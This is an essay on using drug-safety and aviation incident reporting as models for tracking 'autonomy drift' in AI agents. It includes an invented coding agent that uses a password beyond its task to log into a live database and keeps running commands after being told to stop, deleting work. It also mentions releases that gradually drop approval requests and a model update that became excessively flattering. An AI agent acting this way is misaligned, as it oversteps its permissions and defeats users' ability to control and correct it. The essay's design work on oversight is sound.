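# Drug-safety and aviation incident reporting as models for tracking AI autonomy

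## How drug safety and aviation came to collect reports from everyday use

Pharmacovigilance is the collection and study of reports and data on harm from medicines, mainly after they go on sale. Its counterpart in US civil aviation is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a voluntary and confidential scheme that NASA runs and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds. Both depend on people reporting problems they notice during ordinary work. That makes them possible models for tracking whether AI products in daily use are coming to act with less and less human supervision.

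### Flight 514 and the ASRS

On December 1, 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 was flying from Columbus, Ohio, to Washington National Airport when high crosswinds there forced it to divert to Dulles. A controller cleared the Boeing 727 for its approach when it was 44 miles out. The captain took this to mean that he could descend immediately to 1,800 feet, the height that the side view on his approach chart showed for a point six miles from the airport. The chart's overhead view showed a minimum of 3,400 feet before a waypoint called Round Hill, which the flight had not reached. The captain noticed that number during the descent, discussed it with his crew and decided that it did not apply. The aircraft hit Mount Weather, Virginia, at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people aboard.

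The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, blamed the crew's decision to descend, which it attributed to unclear air traffic procedures. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975), the pilots thought that a controller with radar would not clear them until they were past all obstacles, while the controller regarded the flight as doing its own navigation and therefore responsible for its own terrain clearance.

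The investigators also learned that another crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier. That crew descended to 1,800 feet well short of Round Hill, but passed the mountain and landed normally. This was a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The crew flew for United, according to NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996). Since January 1974, United had run an internal program that let pilots report safety problems anonymously and without fear of discipline. The crew looked at the chart again after landing and reported the mistake through the program.

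United responded sensibly, but its warning reached only one control tower outside the company. Its staff contacted the FAA's tower at Dulles and came away believing that controllers would in future clear flights closer to the airport and watch them on radar when they had time. They also showed the chart to several other company pilots, who all read it correctly. They concluded that they didn't need to make a recommendation to the FAA, and sent United's own crews a notice reminding them to check every minimum altitude before starting down. TWA's pilots never received the warning. United's staff also had only one misreading to go on, which looked like a crew's mistake. A second, from a different airline, would have suggested a problem with the chart and the phraseology.

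Pooled reports would not have been enough on their own. The US Air Force and TWA itself had already told the FAA that pilots could misread the phrase "cleared for the approach", and the NTSB listed as a contributing factor that the FAA had known about the problem for several years and been slow to act. But the FAA had no formal channel through which pilots or controllers could report unsafe flight procedures around airports, and witnesses at the public hearing testified that people did not report them because they feared punishment. The witnesses asked for a reporting system that gave immunity to those who used it to make reports.

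The idea was not new. Witnesses had raised the need for a national incident data system in 1958, at the hearings on the law that created the FAA, as NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* records. After Flight 514 it moved quickly. The FAA announced a reporting program in May 1975, signed an agreement with NASA that August, and NASA began taking reports on April 15, 1976. Its researchers built the system on four principles, which NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) lists as still in force:

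- **Voluntary.** Nobody has to file.
- **Confidential.** The staff know at first who sent a report, but they strip out the name and anything else that could identify the sender before anyone outside sees it.
- **Non-punitive.** The FAA waives fines and suspensions for many inadvertent violations that the person reports promptly.
- **Independent.** NASA, which cannot punish a pilot, holds the reports instead of the FAA, which can.

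The ASRS received 1,464 reports and issued 130 alert bulletins in its first quarter of operation, according to an early account by Billings, a NASA physician who helped found it. It now receives more than 10,000 reports in a typical month and has received more than 2.3 million in total. NASA's newsletter editors wrote in 1996 that the system had undoubtedly saved lives, but thirty years later they conceded that the number of accidents prevented is unknowable. NASA's program briefing offers better evidence, though of more modest results. After alerts in 2023, the FAA began correcting a chart, and Los Angeles airport promised to repaint a taxiway marking.

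### Thalidomide and the limits of trials

Drug reporting is older than aviation reporting and began in response to thalidomide. The drug went on sale in Germany in the 1950s as a sedative and a remedy for morning sickness, and doctors in more than 50 countries prescribed it. It damaged the limbs of children in the womb. The review *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* puts the number of affected infants at about 12,000, of whom 40% died. The United States largely avoided this harm because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought the safety data were insufficient and withheld approval.

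Two doctors linked thalidomide to birth defects. William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, wrote to *The Lancet* in December 1961 that about one in five of the women he knew to have taken the drug had borne a severely malformed child, compared with a usual rate of around 1.5%. Widukind Lenz, a German pediatrician, studied the question more systematically, comparing mothers who had taken the drug with the general population and working out which weeks of pregnancy were most dangerous. Both warned the manufacturer, which resisted until newspapers reported the story. In the James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect*, the epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke argues that doctors caught the problem because the deformity was striking and previously almost unheard of. He compares it with diethylstilbestrol, another drug that doctors gave to pregnant women, which caused a rare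 vaginal tumor in some of their daughters. Suspicion of that drug arose about two decades later, when one patient's mother remembered taking it.

Governments did not want to rely on that kind of luck again, and in 1963 the World Health Assembly asked its member states to collect reports of serious drug reactions, especially after a medicine's release. Britain followed in 1964 with the Yellow Card, a form for doctors to report suspected reactions to the regulator, and in 1968 ten countries began sharing their reports through a World Health Organization (WHO) program (Fornasier, Francescon and colleagues, 2018, *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*). The program had 178 members by November 2023, according to the St Vincent and the Grenadines Pharmacovigilance and Drug Information Centre.

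A Yellow Card report requires only a suspicion that a medicine caused harm. Drug regulators therefore use the term "adverse event" for any harmful occurrence after someone takes a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. They look across many such events for a signal, which is information that suggests but does not prove a new or changed risk worth investigating. In the European Union, case reports remain the most common kind of evidence behind the signals that lead to a drug's withdrawal, according to research that Routledge and Bracchi cite in *Improving the spontaneous reporting of suspected adverse drug reactions*.

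Trials before approval can miss rare reactions partly because they include too few patients. If a drug causes a reaction in a fraction *p* of patients, the chance that a trial of *n* patients contains no case is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is close to e^(−*np*). To push that below 5%, *np* has to be about 3, so the trial needs roughly 3/*p* patients. This is the "rule of three". For a reaction that affects one patient in 1,000, the example in the BMJ's *Rare adverse events in clinical trials* (2017), a trial needs 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and the investigators might well attribute a single case to something else. Drugs usually go to market after trials on 3,000 to 4,000 people, according to the FDA's *Clinical Therapeutics and the Recognition of Drug-Induced Disease*. If a reaction affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 has only about a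 one-in-four chance of including any cases.

The FDA lists other weaknesses of trials besides their size. Trials are short, so they miss harm that takes years to appear, as the daughters' tumors did. They enroll few children and old people. They also test the uses the manufacturer has in mind, and doctors later find others. Thalidomide's harm was not rare. At McBride's rate of one in five, by the rule of three, a trial would need about fifteen women exposed at the dangerous stage of pregnancy. A study that small would probably have found a case if it had enrolled women at that stage and followed them until they gave birth.

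### From sender to warning

Suppose a patient breaks out in blisters a week after starting a new tablet. She or her doctor may send a spontaneous report, meaning one that nobody prompted, to the FDA or to the manufacturer, which has to pass it on. Most reports come through manufacturers; the FDA put the share at 95% in older training slides. The report enters a database under standard medical terms, so that "blisters" from one clinic and "bullous rash" from another are filed close together. For years that database was the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), but in March 2026 the FDA began to replace it and several sister databases with a single Adverse Event Monitoring System. Clinical reviewers at the agency read the reports and look for signals, and the agency publishes potential ones in a running list, *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks Identified*. National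 authorities that belong to the WHO program also send their reports to its global database, VigiBase, where a handful of odd cases in one country can be compared with a handful from another.

A pilot who has turned onto the wrong taxiway, for example, can report it to the ASRS online or on paper. Two analysts, most likely retired pilots or controllers, screen the report within five working days. If it describes a live hazard, they can immediately send an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it. They group the report with any others about the same event. Some reports then get a fuller analysis, for which an analyst may phone the pilot to ask what he saw. The analyst can do this because ASRS reports are confidential rather than anonymous, whereas reports to United's program could be anonymous. Afterwards the staff send back the strip of the form that carries the pilot's name as proof of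 filing, enter the record in a public database without identifying details, and destroy the original. The ASRS cannot order anyone to act, so the airport, manufacturer or FAA office that receives an alert decides what to do.

Drug reviewers and ASRS analysts also look for different things. Drug reviewers want to know whether a particular substance causes a particular harm, and how often. ASRS analysts look for weaknesses in a whole working system, including its people, charts, procedures, schedules and machines. Ed Cheaney, who managed the ASRS office for NASA's contractor, and Charles Billings took their method from epidemiology, but they studied human error instead of disease and looked for its causes in the surroundings. Their paper *Application of the Epidemiological Model in Studying Human Error in Aviation* analyzes a report from a co-pilot who had got up at 2:30 for a 5:00 departure.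 The captain descended too slowly to meet a height restriction, the co-pilot mentioned it once or twice and let it go, and the aircraft came too near another. The paper divides the incident into seven linked events, beginning with the work schedule, and none of them involved a fault in the airplane. More than 80% of the reports in those first years described some kind of human error, but Cheaney and Billings also wanted to find hazards that exist in a system before anybody errs, such as easily misread charts.

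### Autonomy drift

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task by taking a series of actions, such as running code or using websites. Autonomy drift is a gradual, unplanned increase, from one release to the next, in how much AI products do without anyone asking for, approving or watching it.

Take an imaginary coding agent. In its first release it asks the user before every command it runs. The second release no longer asks about commands that only read files. The third edits files in the project folder without asking, the fourth installs software it thinks it needs, and the fifth sends finished work to the company's shared code store and mentions this in a summary at the end. Each step saves the user some clicking, and perhaps nobody at the developer ever decided that the product should go from the first behavior to the fifth. (A new "run without asking" mode that the developer designs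 and announces may be unwise, but it is a planned change and so not drift.)

Testing before release could miss this for reasons that partly match those in medicine. One is rarity. An agent that skips a required approval in one task out of 10,000 would most likely pass a test of 3,000 tasks, but would skip about a hundred approvals a day in a product that handles a million tasks daily. Rarity is probably the weakest reason, though, because a developer can run another 30,000 test tasks far more easily than a drug company can recruit another 30,000 patients. A harder problem is that the test may leave out the people and uses that matter, as happened with thalidomide. Testers tend to give an agent short, well-defined tasks, while customers leave it running overnight, connect it to their email, change its settings, and stop reading what they approve after dozens of approval requests.

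A tablet on sale is the same substance that went through the trial, but an AI product changes from version to version, and its behavior can drift gradually. A test of the fifth release against the fourth finds only a small difference, and a test against a fixed limit finds nothing until a release exceeds it. To detect the drift, someone has to run the same test on every release and keep the results. Drift is also harder to notice than the missing limbs caused by thalidomide, because it usually injures nobody and many users will take it for an improvement.

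The cause may also lie outside the model. If the fifth release requests approval less often than the fourth on identical tasks, the product has changed, and a drug-safety-style comparison is the right way to detect that. If the model is the same but a manager has turned off the approval prompts to meet a deadline, or users have begun dismissing them out of habit, the change is in how people use the model, and a study of the model alone would not detect it.

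## Deciding which AI behavior should be reported

A drug company must report events that meet a written definition, which requires that something bad happened to a patient, while a pilot may report anything that seemed unsafe to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). An AI agent that gradually does more without asking could go unreported under both systems if no one is harmed and nothing seems unsafe.

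### What makes a drug report valid

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) requires four things before a company can submit a case: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect medicine, and an adverse event (or one of a few other observations, such as an overdose). The guideline follows an international standard and has applied in the EU since March 2026. A patient's age, sex or initials are enough to make them identifiable, and reporters can withhold their names as long as the company knows that they exist. But a report of "twenty patients" without individual details doesn't count as a case, however serious the illness. The company has to ask for details of each patient, because otherwise it can't tell whether the patients are real or whether other doctors have already reported some of them.

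The company then has 15 days to report any event that is both serious and unexpected. An event is serious if it kills the patient, puts her at immediate risk of death, puts her in hospital or keeps her there longer, disables her, or causes a birth defect. Medical reviewers can also judge an event serious if it might endanger her or need treatment to prevent one of those outcomes. The guideline's examples include convulsions and drug dependency. The risk of death must come from the event as it happened, so a mild allergic reaction is not life-threatening just because a severe one could have killed her.

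The American regulation, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, defines an "unexpected" event as one that is missing from the drug's current label. A reaction that isn't on the label is unexpected even if a pharmacologist predicted it from the drug's chemistry. An event is also unexpected if it is more severe or more specific than the one on the label. For example, if the label mentions only hepatitis, a report of hepatic necrosis, the death of liver tissue, is unexpected. European companies that can't decide whether an event is expected must treat it as unexpected, and they can't call a reaction expected just because other drugs of the same class cause it.

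Companies report events that are not serious, or that are already on the label, on a slower schedule. In the United States, they submit these reports every quarter for the first three years after approval and then once a year.

American reports must also include one or more standard terms for the event, alongside a written account. Companies and regulators generally take these terms from a shared dictionary called MedDRA, which groups narrow terms under broader ones, so a reviewer can count bullous rashes alone or all skin reactions together. The European Medicines Agency also has companies keep the reporter's own words, a sensible precaution because a coder may choose the wrong term and someone may need to check it years later.

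### What the ASRS accepts

The ASRS has no comparable test. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) invites pilots, controllers, mechanics and anyone else to report "actual or potential discrepancies and deficiencies" in aviation safety, so people can report a badly drawn chart before anyone misreads it. NASA encourages people to file when in doubt, even if the incident seemed insignificant. NASA's (2023) sample topics include confusing phraseology and over-reliance on automation.

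Harm makes a drug event reportable, but it takes an aviation event out of the confidential reporting system. NASA refers accident reports to the NTSB and the FAA without removing the names.

Such an open invitation produces uneven data. NASA warns in *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify the reports. Its analysts make them comparable by putting every report into a broad category and coding selected ones in detail. NASA's 16-page *ASRS Coding Form* (2024) includes entries for whether a drone was flying autonomously, following waypoints, under manual control or changing between modes. For drones, aviation reporting therefore already records something close to what would change in a drifting AI product.

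### From hazard to harm

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) divides the path to an accident into four stages. The first is a hazard, a condition in the system that could contribute to harm. The hazard becomes a situation when the system interacts with the outside world. A situation can lead to a near miss or a harm event. Wei and Heim call hazards and situations "issues", and near misses and harm events "incidents".

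Flight 514 fits this scheme well. The misleading approach chart was the hazard, and a crew flying toward Dulles with it was the situation. United's crew had the near miss, and TWA's crash was the harm event. Drug rules mostly cover the last stage, although some countries also require reports of medication errors caught before they reached a patient, and those reports don't need an identifiable patient. The ASRS handles reports of the first three stages and passes reports of the fourth to investigators.

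Part of the argument for reporting early is that harmless incidents far outnumber harmful ones. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm, and another estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harm events. A system that recorded only harmful incidents would miss most of the evidence. Shrishak, a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argued in 2023 that efforts to catalog AI incidents relied on media reports of harm that had already happened, whereas near misses would show how people had prevented a serious incident. He wanted developers and deployers to have incentives to share near misses, with aviation's approach as a guide.

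His argument holds for dangerous moments, such as when an engineer notices that an agent is about to wipe a server. It holds less well for drift, such as an agent's growing habit of sending correct, finished work to the shared code repository without asking. That habit is a hazard in Wei and Heim's sense, but it hasn't come close to harming anyone, so the ASRS's term "potential deficiencies" describes it better than "near miss" does. Accepting reports of hazards could, however, bring in more reports than a system can handle. Wei and Heim warn that reports of issues can overwhelm a system, especially if most are really product complaints, and a popular agent has far more users than the ASRS has pilots.

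### The OECD's form

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has designed a common form for reporting AI incidents. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reduces 88 candidate fields from four existing schemes to 29. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The form also accepts hazards, which the OECD defines as events or circumstances that could plausibly lead to harm, but someone reporting a hazard still has to choose a type of harm.

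The optional fields include most of what a study of drift would need. An OECD report can be complete without the name or version of the AI product, whereas a drug report with no suspect product is invalid. Reporters can also leave out whether somebody used the system in an unintended way and the system's maximum level of autonomy. The autonomy field has four grades, from a system that only supports a human to one that acts with no human in the loop, and these are too coarse to track gradual change. The imaginary coding agent, which asked about every command in its first release and about almost nothing by its fifth, might move up one grade, and the field would not show the other changes. The field also records the most autonomy a system can have, which may be quite different from how autonomously it acted during the incident.

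None of this would be hard to fix, because Perset and colleagues expressly allow others to make more of the fields mandatory. It may be worth doing soon, since the standards bodies ETSI and ISO are considering building on the framework, according to *safety and security are not the same*, an essay on the OECD's AI website. The essay criticizes the form for lacking fields for attacks. Those fields matter for tracking drift as well. If a malicious web page tricks an agent into using a password, that is a security problem, and anyone counting it as drift would be misled about the product.

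Other proposals fill some of the gaps. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the OECD's fields with two other schemes. The European Commission's template focuses on identifying the exact product, down to its software version, while the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, wants technical documents such as model cards. The paper's own template requires the model's name and version. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) draws on the views of 23 experts on the security of AI agents. It offers a preliminary reporting scheme and concludes that reports need to capture autonomy, delegation, memory and interactions between agents.

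A report also needs supporting evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. The trace, a stored record of an agent's instructions, actions, tool calls and approvals, would be the most useful item for investigating drift. Without it, a report that the agent "did something I never asked for" relies on one person's memory of a long conversation.

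### Why drift is hard to report

Even a better form would still be designed for incidents, and drift does not look much like an incident. Ezell and colleagues mention a real agent with remote access to a user's computer that made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. Anyone would report that. But suppose the same agent had already made unrequested changes on fifty occasions without disabling the computer. Those changes would be better evidence of a trend than the single failure, but they would probably go unreported.

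Drug rules cover dangers that are not tied to a particular patient. If an animal study suggests that a medicine causes cancer, for example, the company must tell the regulator as soon as possible, even though it has no patient case to submit. Evidence of drift could be reported the same way. A sharp fall in approval requests from one release to the next is a finding about the product, and it would make little sense to report it as thousands of separate incidents, each tied to a user.

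Timing is another difficulty. Sidhu and colleagues say it is still unresolved when an AI incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. Their template requires start and end dates, though the reporter can mark either as unknown. The end date is when the system returned to normal functioning. A product whose behavior drifts may never return to normal, because each release changes what its users consider normal.

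Users may also like the change. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o and found that it had become excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI was not sure of the cause but suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including an attempt to make better use of user feedback. Something similar could happen with approvals. If users reward an agent for interrupting them less often for approval, the developer's usual measure of satisfaction will improve as the agent drifts.

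The remaining test, taken from drug regulation, is whether an event was unexpected, but most agents have no reference for what is expected. Whether installing software is unexpected depends on what the developer said the agent would do. If the developer said only that the product "completes coding tasks for you", almost anything short of sabotage could count as expected.

### A label for intended autonomy

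Developers could supply the missing label by publishing a short statement of intended autonomy with each release. It would cover what the agent does without asking, what it asks about first, which files and accounts it may use, and how quickly it stops when told to. The template from Sidhu and colleagues comes close, with a mandatory field for intended use and optional fields for actual use and level of autonomy. But the choices for intended use are areas of work, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and a coding agent would have to go under "other". Two releases with the same intended use could also differ greatly in how much they do without being asked.

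If developers published labels stating how their AI products should behave, a departure from the label could be reported even if nobody was injured. The American drug regulation counts "any failure of expected pharmacological action" as an adverse drug experience, so a pill that doesn't work is reportable. (The European guideline leaves this to local rules when the patient suffers no other ill effect.) By analogy, if a developer has stated that its agent asks before installing software and the agent installs some without asking, the product has failed to act as expected, even if nobody minds. Readers could also compare the labels for the first and fifth releases to see how far the developer's intentions had moved, without any user reports.

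The main weakness is that the developer would write the label. A label saying "The agent may take any steps it considers necessary" would make every action expected. Drug companies can't do this so easily, because a regulator approves their labels and because an event more severe or specific than the labeled one still counts as unexpected. An AI scheme could copy the rule on severity and specificity without waiting for a regulator. A label that mentions editing files would then not cover deleting backups, and a general warning that AI agents make mistakes would not cover anything. Loopholes would still matter. Wei and Heim cite research on American states that exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches. Companies there failed to report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that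 closed the loophole.

A label could also hide drift if it changes along with the product. Once a side effect is on a drug's label, new cases no longer need a 15-day report, which is reasonable because doctors now know about it. If the same rule applied to AI agents, a developer could amend the label slightly at every release until the fifth release's label included behavior that would have alarmed users of the first. Periodic drug reports suggest a partial solution, which is for developers to keep reporting how often labeled behavior occurs. Developers could also compare each release with both the current label and the one from a year earlier. Neither step would stop a developer from deliberately building a more autonomous product, but there would be a record of the decision.

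Customers can also change the product's settings, for example by turning off approval prompts. The label can describe only the default and the range of choices, so every report has to record the customer's settings at the time.

### An invented example

In this invented example, the label for a coding agent's current release lists three behaviors. The agent edits files in the project folder without asking. It asks before using any password the user has not given it for the task. When the user tells it to stop, it stops before its next action.

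A programmer asks an AI agent to repair one failing test in a billing program. The agent repairs the test and then reformats forty other files in the folder, which the programmer likes. Next it finds a password in a settings file and uses it to log in to the live customer database to see how the program stores dates. It reads the layout of one table and changes nothing. The programmer notices and types "stop", but the agent runs two more cleanup commands, one of which deletes a folder containing the only copy of an afternoon's work.

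Drug reports can carry several event terms, so one report can cover the whole session with three coded events. The top of the form would give the release, the approval settings (here, the defaults), any sign of an attack (none) and a link to the trace. The rest might look like this:

| Field | Reformatting | Database login | Late stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event code | Unrequested action | Use of access beyond the task | Continuing after a stop instruction |
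| Did the user request it? | No | No | No |
| Did the agent ask first? | No | No | No |
| Access used | Project folder, permitted | Password found in a file, not permitted | Project folder, permitted |
| Consistent with the label? | Unclear | No | No |
| Result | User pleased | No change to the data | Afternoon's work lost |
| Stage | Hazard | Near miss | Harm event |

To apply the older rules, treat the programmer as the patient or the pilot, and the agent as the medicine or the aircraft:

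| Rule | Reformatting | Database login | Late stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug report within 15 days | No | No | No |
| US periodic drug report | No | Yes, as a failure of expected action | Yes |
| ASRS | Yes, if anyone sends it | Yes | Yes |
| OECD form | Only if someone can name a plausible harm | Yes, as a hazard | Yes, as an incident |
| Any departure from the label, with doubtful cases included | Yes | Yes | Yes |

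The 15-day rule would capture none of this, because losing an afternoon's work is far from serious by medical standards. If the folder had held a hospital's only copy of its medication records, the same two commands might have qualified, even though the agent's behavior would have been identical. Sorting by seriousness makes sense for a drug regulator, which is concerned with injury. A system meant to detect drift should sort reports by how far the agent departed from its label and record the damage in a separate field, so that investigators can still attend to the worst cases first.

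The reformatting is the hardest of the three to catch and possibly the most informative, since a habit of doing a little extra could spread to more consequential work. The ASRS would accept a report of it, but a programmer who is happy with the result has no reason to write one. Under the label rule, the reformatting counts as unexpected because the label permits editing files without making clear whether that includes files unrelated to the task, and the rule treats doubtful cases as unexpected. A person or trace-reading software would still have to notice it.

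Two coders might also disagree about it, since one could argue that a request to repair a program implies leaving the code tidy. Olsen (2011), in *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, tested a scheme that sorts the causes of aviation incidents into categories, from individual slips to the influence of management. Air traffic controllers and human-factors specialists both used it to code military air traffic incidents, and agreement on the categories was low within each group. For that reason, the form above avoids causes and mostly asks questions that can be answered from a trace, such as whether the agent asked first. "Did the user request it?" will still need judgment. Before anyone uses NASA-style coding to count agent reports, two people should code the same few hundred traces separately, and the designers should rewrite or drop the questions on which the coders keep disagreeing.

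## Who must report and who may

Drug safety and aviation each have a mandatory reporting channel for companies and a voluntary one for nearly everyone else. The California and New York AI laws let both developers and the public report, but only about the same narrow class of disasters. Neither state has a channel for reporting gradual changes in an agent's behavior.

### What a duty catches and what volunteers catch

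A drug company in the United States must report a serious and unexpected reaction within 15 days. Doctors, pharmacists and patients may report too, but the law doesn't require them to, with a few exceptions such as certain events after vaccination. Companies still depend heavily on these voluntary reports, because they learn of most reactions from people who choose to contact them. If a doctor sees a rash, switches the patient to another drug and tells nobody, the company has nothing to report and has broken no rule. The FDA's older figure of 95% of reports arriving through manufacturers therefore reflects whom people contact and doesn't measure how many reactions the reporting duty uncovers.

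Aviation's compulsory channel depends less on volunteers. The operator of an aircraft must immediately notify the NTSB of any accident, which broadly means a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. It must do the same for certain listed incidents, such as an in-flight fire or a flight control failure. An operator would struggle to hide most of these. The ASRS receives reports of events that perhaps only the people in the cockpit or the control tower noticed. United's early descent toward Dulles was such an event, and the airline had no accident to report.

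An agent that has stopped asking for approval is more like United's flight than TWA's. Unlike United's flight, though, the agent may leave a trace that records every step. A developer that keeps traces can search them for events that no user reported.

### How much volunteers leave out

Most adverse drug reactions never reach a regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a systematic review, collected 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated under-reporting numerically. It calculated the percentage of reactions found through intensive data collection that never reached the local, regional or national reporting system. The median was 94%, so the reporting fraction, the share of real events that somebody reports, was about 6%. In the middle half of the studies, the missing share ranged from 82% to 98%. A single report could therefore represent about six reactions or fifty,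 which makes a count of reports a poor guide to how often events occur.

A regulator doesn't need a report of every case of nausea when the drug's label already lists it, so the 94% under-reporting rate overstates the loss of useful information. But doctors also failed to report serious reactions. In the general-practice studies that made the comparison, the median under-reporting rate was 80% for the more serious reactions and 95% for all reactions. In the hospital studies, 95% of the more serious reactions also went unreported.

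*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviews 65 papers, most of them surveys, on why health professionals underreport. It sorts the reasons using the "seven deadly sins" that the British drug-safety physician Bill Inman proposed in 1976, along with some later additions. The table lists the main reasons, and its last column gives an invented equivalent for someone using a coding agent.

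| Reason for not reporting | Studies that found it, out of 65 | Average share of respondents | What an agent's user might think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of what to report, or how | 56 | 37.8% | "I didn't know that counted" |
| Lethargy, including lack of time | 55 | 33.3% | "I have a deadline" |
| Complacency about products on the market | 30 | 28.6% | "They must have tested this" |
| Diffidence about reporting a mere suspicion | 29 | 26.9% | "I probably worded the request badly" |
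| Insecurity about the cause | 22 | 34.4% | "It could have been my settings" |
| Fear of a lawsuit | 19 | 19.5% | "My company could get sued over this" |
| No felt duty to report | 12 | 20.9% | "That's the developer's job" |

Fear of a lawsuit ranks well below ignorance and lethargy among the reasons for not reporting, so protecting reporters would solve only part of the problem in medicine. Age, sex and profession made little difference to whether people reported. The surveys may underrepresent people who don't report, since somebody who ignores reporting forms may well ignore questionnaires too. Response rates were as low as 16%, and none of the studies described the people who had not replied.

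Training seems to increase reporting. The Cochrane review *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) found 15 studies of attempts to raise reporting, eight of them randomized trials. Five studies, with 21,655 participants, tested an education session combined with a reminder card and a copy of the reporting form. Professionals who received this combination sent about three times as many reports as those who carried on as usual (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.9). Their reports on new drugs rose more than eightfold, though only two studies measured this. The reviewers rated all of this evidence as low-certainty.

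Tripling a reporting fraction of 6% would still leave 82% of reactions unreported. The effect of training also fades, according to research that García-Abeijon and colleagues cite, and an AI developer can't hold classes for millions of customers. A more practical remedy comes from a single study in the Cochrane review, in which a hospital added questions about drug reactions to its standard discharge form and received about twice as many reports. Similarly, a coding agent could end some tasks by asking whether it had done anything the user didn't want. It is unclear whether simply adding a "report a problem" link would help, because the reviewers couldn't tell whether a link in patients' electronic records made any difference. The evidence on fines and financial incentives was just as weak.

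None of the 15 studies counted false reports. That is a serious omission for anyone designing a reporting system for AI, because a prompt shown to millions of users could produce more mistaken reports than staff could read.

### The AI channels in late 2026

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act sets no deadline in days for these models, but a voluntary code of practice does. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

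The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several harms, which include death, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure (European Commission, 2025, draft guidance). As a result, no deadline clearly applies if a model behaves in a way nobody intended but causes no concrete harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Article 73 of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and the deadline is normally 15 days, according to Freshfields. A general coding agent would not usually count as high-risk.

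California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The report must include the date and nature of the incident, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The public can also report these incidents, but no others, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). They mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which an analysis for the California State Assembly puts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Certain kinds of dangerous deception by a model also count.

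Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends this approach, arguing that the law deals with demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones and that the reports will help legislators refine it. But a high threshold produces few reports to learn from. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) describes another provision that comes closer to tracking drift. The largest developers must summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months, even if no incident has occurred. For tracking drift, a similar summary of how often agents act without approval would be far more useful than another category of reportable disaster.

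New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will report to the state's financial regulator, and members of the public may report through the same mechanism, according to IRMI. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that developers will have much less time to report than in California. The final version of the act adopted some of California's key definitions, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it may not bring in more kinds of incident than California's law does, despite the shorter deadline.

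In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a technology-industry coalition of more than 120 organizations, published a draft of a broader scheme for comment, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes the terms. Members would have to report when an AI system enters someone else's system without authorization, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorized. They would also have to report certain near misses and preserve traces. An agent's belief that it was in a simulation would not exempt a member from reporting. Joining is voluntary, and the draft has no formal safe harbor to shield members from some of the consequences of reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to the alliance, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

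SAFE would have organizations send evidence by fixed deadlines, which is closer to aviation's compulsory reporting than to NASA's ASRS, although a neutral body would run SAFE instead of a government. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites the ASRS as a model, but the ASRS relies on individuals describing what they saw. An Nvidia executive also told Axios that the software surrounding an agent could serve as its flight recorder. In aviation, the NTSB investigates accidents and uses flight recorders, while the ASRS does neither.

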